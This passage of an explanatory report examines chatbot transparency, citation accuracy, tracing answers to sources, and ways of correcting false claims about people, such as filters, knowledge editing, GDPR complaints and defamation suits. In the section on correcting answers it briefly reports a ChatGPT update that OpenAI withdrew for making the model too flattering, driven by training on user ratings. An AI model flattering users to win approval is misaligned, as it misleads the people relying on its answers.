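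Security and trade secrecy are not good reasons for a company to withhold the date on which it changed a prompt or filter, or a sentence on the purpose. Competitors would learn little from an entry such as "October 7: changed the instructions on elections", but a user who had noticed different answers that week would learn the likely cause.

### Scoring the companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the latest edition, from December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and what happens once people start using the models.

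Some of that fall comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) raised the bar for several indicators and scored xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies submitted reports on themselves, while the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A low score can therefore mean that a company didn't submit a report.

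The index also goes out of date quickly. It scored OpenAI on o3, a model the company scheduled for removal from ChatGPT in August 2026. It gives companies credit for disclosures whether or not anyone can confirm them.

Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, warned in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favor private over public disclosure. The US purchasing guidance fits that description, since companies send their documents to federal agencies.

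### The European Union's training-data summaries

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union has required companies that put a new general-purpose model on its market to publish a summary of what they trained it on, using a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*, companies must post the summary on their website and everywhere they distribute the model, but can give less detail about data they licensed.

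Enforcement began a year later, on August 2, 2026. The EU can now fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began. The Commission won't audit the training content itself, but it can act on complaints.

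The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for the summaries that week. It found 39 and thought about 20 more were due (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It mostly gave them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many were hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the law, and the group came across some others by accident. It found only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, though the group accepts that the company may not have to publish a second one if it built Sol from Luna.

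The template has a question about which websites a company collected from, but none of the companies named them. Most reported using Common Crawl without giving the version. DFRLab found almost no Pravda pages in the archive one year and tens of thousands the next, so a reader who doesn't know the version can't tell whether it included the propaganda.

The group based its grades on its own reading of the law and published them only five days after regulators gained their powers. But even a summary that met every requirement would cover only the first of the four steps that produce an answer.

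### Making a record hard to falsify

Grokipedia relabeled old decisions in its log, and DiResta and Robertson discovered this only because another research group had saved a copy. Cryptography can serve much of the same purpose as that saved copy.

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common method, always gives 64 characters. If someone changes one comma in the file, the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute its hash and compare it with the one the developer published to check that they have the same file.

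A hash is also useful when the file is secret. A company could publish the hash of its system prompt each time the prompt changes, so that outsiders could see the date of each change without reading the prompt. If a court later ordered the company to hand over the prompt from a particular day, the court could check that the text matched the published hash. The company would need to add a secret random string to the prompt before computing the hash, because otherwise outsiders could guess the wording and test their guesses.

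To stop a company from going back and replacing old hashes, an operator can keep them in an append-only log, which works as follows:

1. The operator adds a new entry containing the date and the hash.
2. Software combines that entry with the fingerprint of the whole log so far and hashes the result, giving a new fingerprint: *F*ₙ = hash(*F*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*).
3. Anyone can save the latest fingerprint, which is only 64 characters.
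4. Later, they recompute the fingerprints from the public entries. If someone has altered or deleted an old entry, every fingerprint from that point on comes out different and the saved one no longer matches.

GitHub works roughly like this, because Git, the software behind it, identifies each saved version by a hash that depends on the versions before it. OpenAI could rewrite the history of the Model Spec there, but anyone with an earlier copy could detect the change. Browser makers rely on a more elaborate log for the certificates that authenticate websites, so the technique works at a very large scale.

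Someone still has to save the fingerprints and compare them with other people's, because a dishonest operator could show one log to journalists and another to everyone else. The publisher of the *Small Soviet Encyclopedia* did something similar in 1941, when it sold two versions of the same volume. If two readers had different fingerprints for the same entry, they would know the operator had shown them different logs.

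| Record | What it would prove | What it would not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of downloadable weights | That a copy is the file the developer released | That the developer's own chatbot runs on it |
| Hash of a private prompt | That a prompt handed over later is the one the company registered | What the prompt contains, or that the chatbot used it |
| Append-only log | That nobody has altered or removed past entries | That the company recorded every change |

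The main weakness, shown in the last column, is that a company could register one prompt and run another, by accident or on purpose. xAI blamed Grok's worst episode on old instructions that a software update had brought back. Those instructions would not have appeared in a log of prompts unless the log also covered that software.

Special hardware can narrow this gap. Some chips can sign a statement of which software a server has loaded, and a user's device can check the statement against a public log before sending anything. In 2024, Apple introduced such a system to protect privacy when an iPhone can't handle an AI request itself. The phone won't send data to a server whose software isn't in the log. A chatbot company could use the same design to show which weights and prompt produced an answer, although it would have to register each new version before using it, and users would have to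 trust the chip's manufacturer.

Such a log would also contain many harmless changes. System prompts often include the current date, so a hash of the full text would change every day unless the company left the date out. Companies also convert weights to less precise numbers to save money, which changes the hash and sometimes the answers. Readers would have to rely on a short note from the company beside each entry to tell a routine change from one worth checking.

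## Tracing an answer to its sources

With a complete log of prompts and model versions, a reader could see when a chatbot changed, but not why it gives three million as the death toll of the Bengal famine. For that, the reader needs to know where the figure came from. If the chatbot fetched it from a web page, it can link to that page. If the figure came from the model's weights, thousands of pages may have contributed to it, and the chatbot has no list of them.

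Users often can't tell whether an answer came from retrieved sources or from the model's weights. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Answers with citations had nine on average, but a small share of the 2,848 answers had none, probably because the model had relied on its weights.

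### Where the trail breaks

When a chatbot does search, mistakes can enter in the choice of documents, in the writing and in the links.

The search may pick a poor document. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters collected many examples for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland, and did not mention that he had stayed on through two changes to the constitution. Other answers used satire as a factual source, and one about Chinese exports cited an eBay listing.

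Chatbots also don't search the way a search engine does, so a user can't assume that Google would have ranked a cited page highly. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarizes several audits. In one, covering 55,393 searches, nearly 30% of the websites cited in Google's AI summaries were missing from the first page of ordinary results. Another compared the sources from Google Search, its AI summaries and Gemini two lists at a time, and on average less than a fifth of each pair's combined sources appeared in both lists. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) reports that the lists also change when researchers repeat a question or reword it slightly.

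Some of the pages were themselves written by a model, as Grokipedia's links to Grok's own chats show. A detection program classed about 16% of the distinct sources in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit as AI-generated, but such programs make mistakes in both directions, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

The model may then misread a good document. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", but its source was an interview in which a Czech politician gave that as an opinion. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on a Georgian broadcaster's website and wrote that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one.

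A model can write a sentence from its weights and then attach a page that looks relevant. If the page happens to support the sentence, readers can still use it to check the claim, even though the claim didn't come from there. If the page doesn't support the sentence, the result is what the Finnish broadcaster Yle called a "ceremonial citation". Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, found one in the article on the Canadian singer Feist. Grokipedia had copied Wikipedia's text and added that the singer's father died in May 2021, citing a magazine's 2017 ranking of indie rock songs.

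Sometimes a chatbot links to a page that has never existed. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK found invented addresses that appeared to lead to its own site, and worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted articles on divisive subjects.

The links beside an answer are also not a full list of its sources, because a page can influence the answer without being cited. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites work that distinguishes the pages a chatbot apparently visited from the smaller number it cited.

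### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually measure citations with two numbers. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, borrowed the idea of verifiability from Wikipedia's rule and turned it into scores:

- Citation recall is the share of checkable statements that their citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

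Suppose a chatbot's answer on the Bengal famine makes 10 checkable statements and has 12 links. A reviewer opens every link and finds that 7 of the statements have full support, and that 8 of the links back up the sentence beside them. Then

citation recall = 7 / 10 = 70%

citation precision = 8 / 12 ≈ 67%.

A chatbot that cited every page on the internet for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision, while one that cited a single source correctly and left nine other statements uncited would have high precision but low recall. Sometimes a sentence needs more than one source. If it says that cycling is good for the heart and lowers cholesterol, and one page covers the heart while another covers cholesterol, neither page fully supports the sentence, but together they do. Liu, Zhang and Liang count both citations as correct.

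Studies also differ over what needs a citation. Liu, Zhang and Liang counted every statement about the outside world, even obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic". Others leave out statements that nobody would look up. This choice can change recall a good deal, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

Neither number measures whether an answer is true. If a chatbot copied three sentences from a site in the Pravda network and linked to it each time, it would score 100% on both.

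The scores also don't measure what kind of source supports a claim. In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) classified nearly 600,000 citations from 1,000 matched pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles. A smaller share of Grokipedia's citations went to academic work and journalism, and a larger share went to user posts and publications from advocacy groups and think tanks. This seems to conflict with Triedman and Mantzarlis's finding that more of Grokipedia's most-cited websites are academic than of Wikipedia's. But they looked only at each encyclopedia's top 100 sites at launch, whereas Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified every citation in articles collected in September 2026. Their sample consists of Wikipedia's most frequently edited subjects, so it doesn't represent either site as a whole.

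### What the tests found

The first large measurement, from early 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 questions to each of four search tools with built-in language models, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, and had people check the citations. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have worse citations, probably because the tools with accurate citations often copied or closely paraphrased web pages, whether or not the text answered the question. With only four tools, that pattern could easily be due to which ones the researchers picked.

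In February 2025 the Tow Center tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt, for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in the Columbia Journalism Review. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, pasted an excerpt from each article into each tool, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT named the wrong article in 134 of its 200 answers and expressed doubt in only 15. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages.

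Few people use a chatbot to find the article a paragraph came from, and the researchers ran each query once, so these are not error rates for ordinary questions. The models are also several generations old. But the test isolates the skill of matching a known text to its URL, and it shows that chatbots in early 2025 often gave a URL whether or not they had found the article.

The EBU and BBC study is closer to ordinary use. In May and June 2025, broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions from their audiences, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

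They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, ahead of accuracy problems at 20%. Gemini's rate of significant sourcing problems was 72%, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average for sourcing problems would have been about 18%.

Part of Gemini's score may come from the study's design. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and Gemini often wrote phrases such as "according to CBC News" while linking to another source or giving no link. A user who asks a plain question would see less of this. The journalists were also judging how chatbots treated their own employers, some of whom are suing OpenAI over copyright. Still, a reviewer's grievances are less likely to affect a check of whether the linked page contains the claim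 than a judgment about tone.

The chatbots were improving, as the share of answers to the BBC's own questions with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures at a United Nations meeting in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so they are the latest from this series. However, they describe models that the companies have since replaced.

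### Research agents

The newest tests cover research agents, which search the web for many minutes and write a long report with dozens of links. These are the products most like a reference work with footnotes.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked whether the links cited by language models opened. When one failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine. If the archive had a copy, the page had existed and later disappeared. If not, the model had probably made up the address. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of links failed, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. The archive doesn't save everything, so some of those pages may have been real.

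The two research agents in the study invented 10.7% of the addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for ordinary chatbots with search. Nearly all of that gap came from Google's agent, which gave about 113 links per question. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, and most of its dead links led to pages that had once existed. Every dead link from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models appeared to be invented, which suggests that those models sometimes wrote addresses from their weights. All these models date from 2024 and 2025.

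A working link can still fail to support a claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluates commercial research agents and warns that working, on-topic links can hide factual errors. An auditor who checks only for dead links would miss these errors.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces where the errors get in. A research agent is usually several programs that pass notes to each other. Searchers fetch and condense pages, researchers write notes from what the searchers found, and an orchestrator turns the notes into the report. Hirsch and colleagues gave 20 questions to each of three leading open-source systems. For each question, they compared up to ten sentences from each program with the material that program had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if the material didn't support it, if it drew on unsourced notes, or if it lacked needed citations.

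| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing or quoting one document | 3.8% | 0.9–6.4% | 14.9% |
| Summarizing all the results of a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing a chapter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The programs did well with one document but much worse when they had to combine several and keep track of which document each fact came from.

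Many of these mistakes were missing or incomplete citations on otherwise sound sentences. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, and about 31% of its errors were statements that nothing in its material supported. These percentages are rough because a model did the judging, and it agreed with human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. The systems also used small, cheap models for some steps (TrajectoryKit used one for every step), which commercial products may not do.

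The researchers raised citation recall by about five points, without making the reports worse, by telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use unsourced information and giving it original excerpts instead of the rewritten notes. Saving the agent's full activity log would not replace these changes. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that such logs record which pages an agent opened but often not which page supports which claim.

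### Matching an answer to training text

When a claim comes from the weights, there is no fetched page to check. Researchers can sometimes search the training text instead, and in 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released a tool that does this for its OLMo models. OLMoTrace works on a finished answer:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word somewhere in the training text.
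2. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, since a phrase like "in the middle of the" would match millions of documents.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely they relate to the question and answer.
4. It highlights the stretches, and the user can click on one to read the documents.

This takes a few seconds, even though the training text contains trillions of tokens. The institute sorted the text in advance, so the software can look up a phrase much as a reader uses a book's index.

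If the famine answer contains an unusual phrase about the 1945 inquiry, OLMoTrace might find the history website where that phrase appears. The match proves that the website was in the training text, but not that the model learned the death toll from it, since thousands of other documents may give the same figure in different words and the tool doesn't detect paraphrases. For the same reason, an answer with no match isn't necessarily invented. A match also isn't evidence that the claim is true, because the training text contains the errors and propaganda of the web it came from.

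A second family of tools tries to estimate which documents actually caused an answer. The ideal test would be to train the model again without one document and see whether the answer became less likely. Nobody can afford to do that for billions of documents, so researchers approximate it with calculus. During training, each document pushes the weights slightly in some direction. The software works out the push from a document *d* and the push that would make the answer *a* more likely, and measures how well they line up:

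influence of *d* on *a* ≈ *g*ₐ · *H*⁻¹*g*_d

Here *g*ₐ and *g*_d are the two pushes, and *H* describes how sharply the model's errors rise as its weights move in each direction. A large positive number means the document made the answer more likely. For large models, *H* is far too big to compute exactly, so researchers have to estimate it, which adds a second approximation to a formula that is already approximate.

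In 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google compared influence estimates of this kind with keyword search, using a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens of text. The influence estimates were better at finding documents that changed the model's predictions, while keyword search was better at finding documents that stated the fact. Some influential documents didn't contain the fact and had only made a certain kind of answer, or a certain name, more likely. The influential documents and those that stated the fact overlapped more as models grew.

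A reader checking a reference work wants a document that gives good grounds for believing a statement. The documents that caused the model to produce the statement may be no use as evidence for it. They matter more to someone investigating a slant, who would want to know if the most influential documents behind an answer about Taiwan came from Chinese state newspapers, even if the answer was accurate.

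Both kinds of tool need the training text, and influence estimates also need the weights. Outsiders have neither for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the training-data summaries that the EU requires are too vague to replace the text. OpenAI or Google could run such a tool privately and show users the results, but the results would also show publishers which of their articles the company had used, and many publishers are suing AI companies.

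So researchers use open models as substitutes, as Waight and colleagues did when they gave Llama 2 extra training on Chinese state news. This kind of retraining provides the strongest evidence available that a body of text changes a model's answers, but it tests thousands of documents at once and can't trace a particular sentence in an answer to its source.

### How often readers open the sources

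A link helps only readers who open it, and in surveys a fair number say they do. Press Gazette reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, a little under half of chatbot news users said they always or often clicked through, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower figure from an Ipsos survey in Britain, in which one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked on links. Ipsos did that survey for a publishers' organization, which has an interest in a low figure.

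Records of what people do give much lower numbers. Lieb and Athena Chapekis used the browsing data of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. According to findings quoted by the blog Pixel Envy, people who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% for those who saw no summary. Those who saw a summary clicked on a link inside it in 1% of visits.

Some of the drop from 15% to 8% may occur because Google shows summaries more often for questions that need only a short answer. The 1% is harder to reconcile with what people report. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often clicked the links. If "often" meant only one time in four, those people alone would have clicked in about 8% of visits. The survey covered several countries and Pew's data only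 one, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap.

There is little evidence from inside chatbots about how often people click on links. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes a leaked OpenAI file in which links to one popular page appeared 610,775 times and drew 4,238 clicks, or 0.69%. Most other pages in the file had lower click rates. An answer with nine links counts as nine appearances, so the share of answers in which someone clicks on a link must be higher. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the file is genuine or typical.

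The Decoder reports that, among chatbot users who click through to news, 44% said they did so to verify the facts and 43% to find out about the source. Both figures are higher than for people who click from search engines or social media.

Wikipedia's readers rarely open the footnotes either. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found in 2020 that about one page view in 300 led to a click on a reference. At that rate, an article with 30,000 views would still get about a hundred clicks, and any of those readers who found that a source didn't support the text could fix it for everyone who came later. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, so if that person doesn't open the link, the source usually goes unchecked.

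A link that the reader doesn't open can be worse than no link. The BBC found that people are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, even when the answer is wrong. A company that adds links without making them more accurate therefore gains trust it hasn't earned.

If users won't check an answer's sources, the company can do some of the checking before it shows the answer, and dead links are the easy part. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program that tests each address and let three models use it to correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model ran the same check but kept proposing addresses that had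 just failed it.

Checking whether a page supports the sentence that cites it takes more work because a model has to read both, and the model can be wrong. The model Hirsch and colleagues used for this disagreed with people on about a quarter of sentences. A company that relied on such a check would catch many bad citations but miss some, and it would reject some good ones.

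## Correcting a wrong answer

No automatic check will catch every wrong answer, and sometimes the first person to notice one is the person it describes. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). The answer also included true details, such as the number and sex of his children and his home town, so a neighbor might well have believed it.

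If the same sentence had appeared on Wikipedia, Holmen could have deleted it in a minute. The site's policy against editing one's own biography makes an exception for removing libel.

### How long errors last on Wikipedia

Obvious damage to a Wikipedia article usually disappears quickly. When Fernanda Viégas and colleagues studied page histories in 2004, half of the edits that wiped out most of a page lasted less than three minutes. Software now undoes much crude vandalism within seconds.

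False text that looks like an ordinary article is harder to catch. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 English Wikipedia articles about things that did not exist, all of which editors eventually flagged as hoaxes and deleted. Volunteers check new articles, usually within an hour, and the researchers timed each hoax from that check until someone flagged it. Editors flagged 90% within an hour, 92% within a day and 96% within a month, while about one in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year.

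The study could count only the hoaxes that somebody caught, so the real share of long-lived ones is probably higher. It also left out false sentences in otherwise accurate articles, because Wikipedia has no tag that researchers could use to find them. Such sentences are the errors most likely to hurt a living person. In 2005 an anonymous editor wrote that people had once suspected the journalist John Seigenthaler of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations, and the claim stayed up for about four months.

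A few Wikipedia hoaxes lasted for years. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened, held a "good article" rating for about five years until 2012. An article on "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented Aboriginal god, lasted almost ten years, and at least one nonfiction book listed the god as real. Reading carefully doesn't help much. In a study by Kumar and colleagues, people shown a hoax beside a genuine article picked out the hoax only 66% of the time. A program got 86% by also using evidence outside the page, such as the author's editing history and how many other articles mentioned the subject.

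When somebody does notice, though, one edit fixes the page.

### What a company can do about a complaint

When a chatbot makes a false statement, the company has to make that statement less likely in future answers, because there is no page to edit. It can do this in several ways.

| Remedy | How fast it acts | How long it lasts | What other people can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | Unknown | Only as long as any change it leads to | Nothing |
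| Block on a name or detail | Hours or days | Until the company removes it | An error, or a gap they may not notice |
| Corrected web pages | Days, once the search finds them | While the search keeps finding them | The page, if the chatbot links to it |
| Fine-tuning | Days or weeks | Perhaps until the next model | Only the answers |
| Editing a stored fact | Minutes of computing, plus testing | Perhaps until the next model | Only the answers |
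| Changing the training data | Months | As long as the company keeps the filter | Nothing |

Most chatbots have a thumbs-down button, but the company can't tell from a rating which sentence was false, and the user gets no decision on the complaint. Companies mainly use ratings to train models to give answers users like, which can cause trouble. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' ratings.

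Blocks are faster. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped expose a bribery scheme but whom an earlier version had described as going to prison for it. Another was David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Blocking a name also affects everyone else who shares it and hides true information about the person. OpenAI has since built a narrower filter that can hide particular details about a public figure while ChatGPT continues to discuss them, according to Alberta OIPC's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026). A filter hides the false claim without changing the weights that produced it.

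OpenAI also uses web search to handle correction requests, so that ChatGPT answers from current pages about the person. This seems to have helped Holmen, since ChatGPT stopped repeating the murder story once it began searching the web for people's names. But Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* that a system may still retrieve an old document after adding a new one. For example, after Elizabeth II died, it could find an earlier article and name her as Scotland's head of state.

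One system rewrites or deletes old entries whenever a new document contradicts them. This made answers about changing news 7 to 13 percentage points more accurate with one model and 6 to 10 points with another. It gave little or no benefit when a change had to be worked out from several facts. A company can do this with its own collection of documents, but it can't rewrite other people's websites.

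Search helps even less when the claim is an invention, because people rarely publish pages saying that an imaginary event didn't happen. Charlie Savage, a *New York Times* reporter, describes running into this problem in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026). The Grokipedia article about him said that a *National Review* writer had accused him on August 4, 2020 of quoting selectively from a plea agreement in a July 30 story. Neither piece existed. A volunteer asked Grok to read Savage's blog post about the errors and correct them, but Grok refused because the request was vague and the only evidence came from the article's subject.

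Savage thought this was a reasonable general policy. On the second attempt, the volunteer challenged only the claim about the quotation and added a Justice Department press release, which showed that the plea agreement dated from August 19, later than both imaginary articles. Grok deleted the claim, and Savage later got it to fix or remove most of the others. This correction relied on an impossible date, which most invented stories don't contain, and a few months later the request would have joined Grokipedia's stalled queue.

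Changing the training data takes longest. The *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) from Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes a person who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of any of their data used in training. OpenAI said its training text has no index of people, so it could not find every mention of someone. It searched for the person's email address, found no match, and promised to filter their verified details out of future training. The regulator treated the complaint as resolved in April 2025, almost two years after the request.

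Such a filter might not have helped Holmen. No known web page accused him of murder, so the model probably made up the story because it had so little real text about him, and removing that text would leave it with even less.

### Editing a fact inside the model

Researchers have also tried to change a single fact in the weights without retraining the whole model, which they call knowledge editing. The best-known early method, ROME, dates from 2022 and treats one large grid of weights, *W*, as a lookup table. When a question mentions the British monarchy, the grid receives a list of numbers *k* and returns another list, *Wk*, which leads the model towards "Elizabeth II". The editing software works out the list *v* that would lead to "Charles III" and changes the grid to

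*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ

where *u* is a list of numbers chosen so that *u*ᵀ*k* = 1. The new grid then returns *W*′*k* = *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*, as intended. For a different fact, with input *j*, the result shifts by (*v* − *Wk*) multiplied by *u*ᵀ*j*. The software chooses *u* to keep that number small for typical inputs, but a model stores far too many facts for it to be zero for all of them.

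Researchers usually judge an edit by the three tests that *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) sets out:

| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: does the fact change? | Who is the British monarch? | Charles III |
| Generality: does it hold under rewording? | Who sits on the throne in London? | Charles III |
| Locality: are other facts untouched? | Who is the king of Spain? | Felipe VI, as before |

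*SCAN* (2026) adds a fourth test, which uses general exam questions to check whether the editing has made the model worse overall.

An edit can pass all of these and still leave the model contradicting itself. When Elizabeth II died, Canada and Australia got a new head of state, Camilla became queen, William became heir, and senior English barristers changed from Queen's Counsel to King's Counsel. Someone who hears the news can work out most of this. A model learned each fact from different sentences, and an edit to one fact may not affect the rest. According to Li, Liu and colleagues, current methods "reliably update facts but not all their implications" and generally do worse than retrieval or fine-tuning. The edit also has to preserve facts about the past, such as that Elizabeth II was the monarch in 1990.

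Recent results have weakened even the claim that editing reliably changes the target fact. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues found that edits succeeded only 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, although earlier studies had reported near-perfect scores. The scores differed mainly because the earlier tests fed the model the correct answer word by word, which a user doesn't do, and checked only whether it could predict the next word.

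The usual check for side effects may also be too easy. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) found that most edited models scored about the same as the originals on a common set of multiple-choice questions, but comparing the models' answers before and after editing showed clearer differences between methods.

Some of the pessimism may also come from poor tests. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports that several older methods carried edits over to new questions unexpectedly well when tested on the latest models, used as ordinary chatbots. A company would also need to make thousands of edits, and each could disturb earlier ones. *LOKI* (2026) addresses this by restricting changes to directions in the weights that existing knowledge uses little. No major chatbot company has announced that it corrects facts by editing its models' weights.

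### Complaints to regulators

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors about them corrected. In March 2025, the Vienna privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint with Norway's regulator on Holmen's behalf, based on the accuracy rule. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model. The case went to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European subsidiary, and was still pending about ten months after filing, according to noyb's case page. An earlier complaint, about a public figure's date of birth, was still pending after 19 months, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

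A joint taskforce of European regulators had already found in May 2024 that OpenAI's measures were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). But the only final penalty over ChatGPT's launch was Italy's fine of €15 million, mostly for breaches other than inaccuracy, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that informal pressure achieved more. For example, within weeks of Italy's temporary ban in 2023, OpenAI gave people a way to keep their data out of training.

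In May 2026, after a three-year joint investigation, Canada's regulators found that OpenAI hadn't given everyone an easy and effective way to correct information about themselves, and that until recently it hadn't checked how accurate ChatGPT's statements about people were. OpenAI agreed to explain within six months how people can challenge what it holds about them, and to send the regulators quarterly reports. It also told them that it had retired the models they investigated. This removes those models' errors from ChatGPT, but the newer models may repeat them.

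### Defamation suits

The GDPR protects people and not companies, so a publishing house in Munich used German civil law against Google. LG München I (2026), the court that heard the case, set out how its complaint progressed:

- January 20, 2026: A search for the publisher's name plus the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's own autocomplete suggested, produced an AI summary. It began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices.
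- February 2: The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, so they filled in its online form.
- February 10: The same search produced much the same accusations.
- February 24: Google asked for more information.
- April 23: By the time of the hearing, the summary had changed and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google argued that the court no longer needed to act.
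- May 28: The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

The summary had mixed in complaints about unrelated companies, and the source it listed first didn't mention the publisher. The judges held Google directly responsible because the summary was Google's own statement, not a list of what others had written. Google said users could check the links, but the court replied that the chance to disprove a claim doesn't excuse making it. The court also pointed out that if Google weren't liable, the publisher would have nobody to sue, since no website had made the accusation. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that Google would appeal.

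US courts have been harder on people who sue. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who got that answer soon realized it was wrong, and ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes. The Georgia court gave those warnings much more weight than the Munich court gave Google's links.

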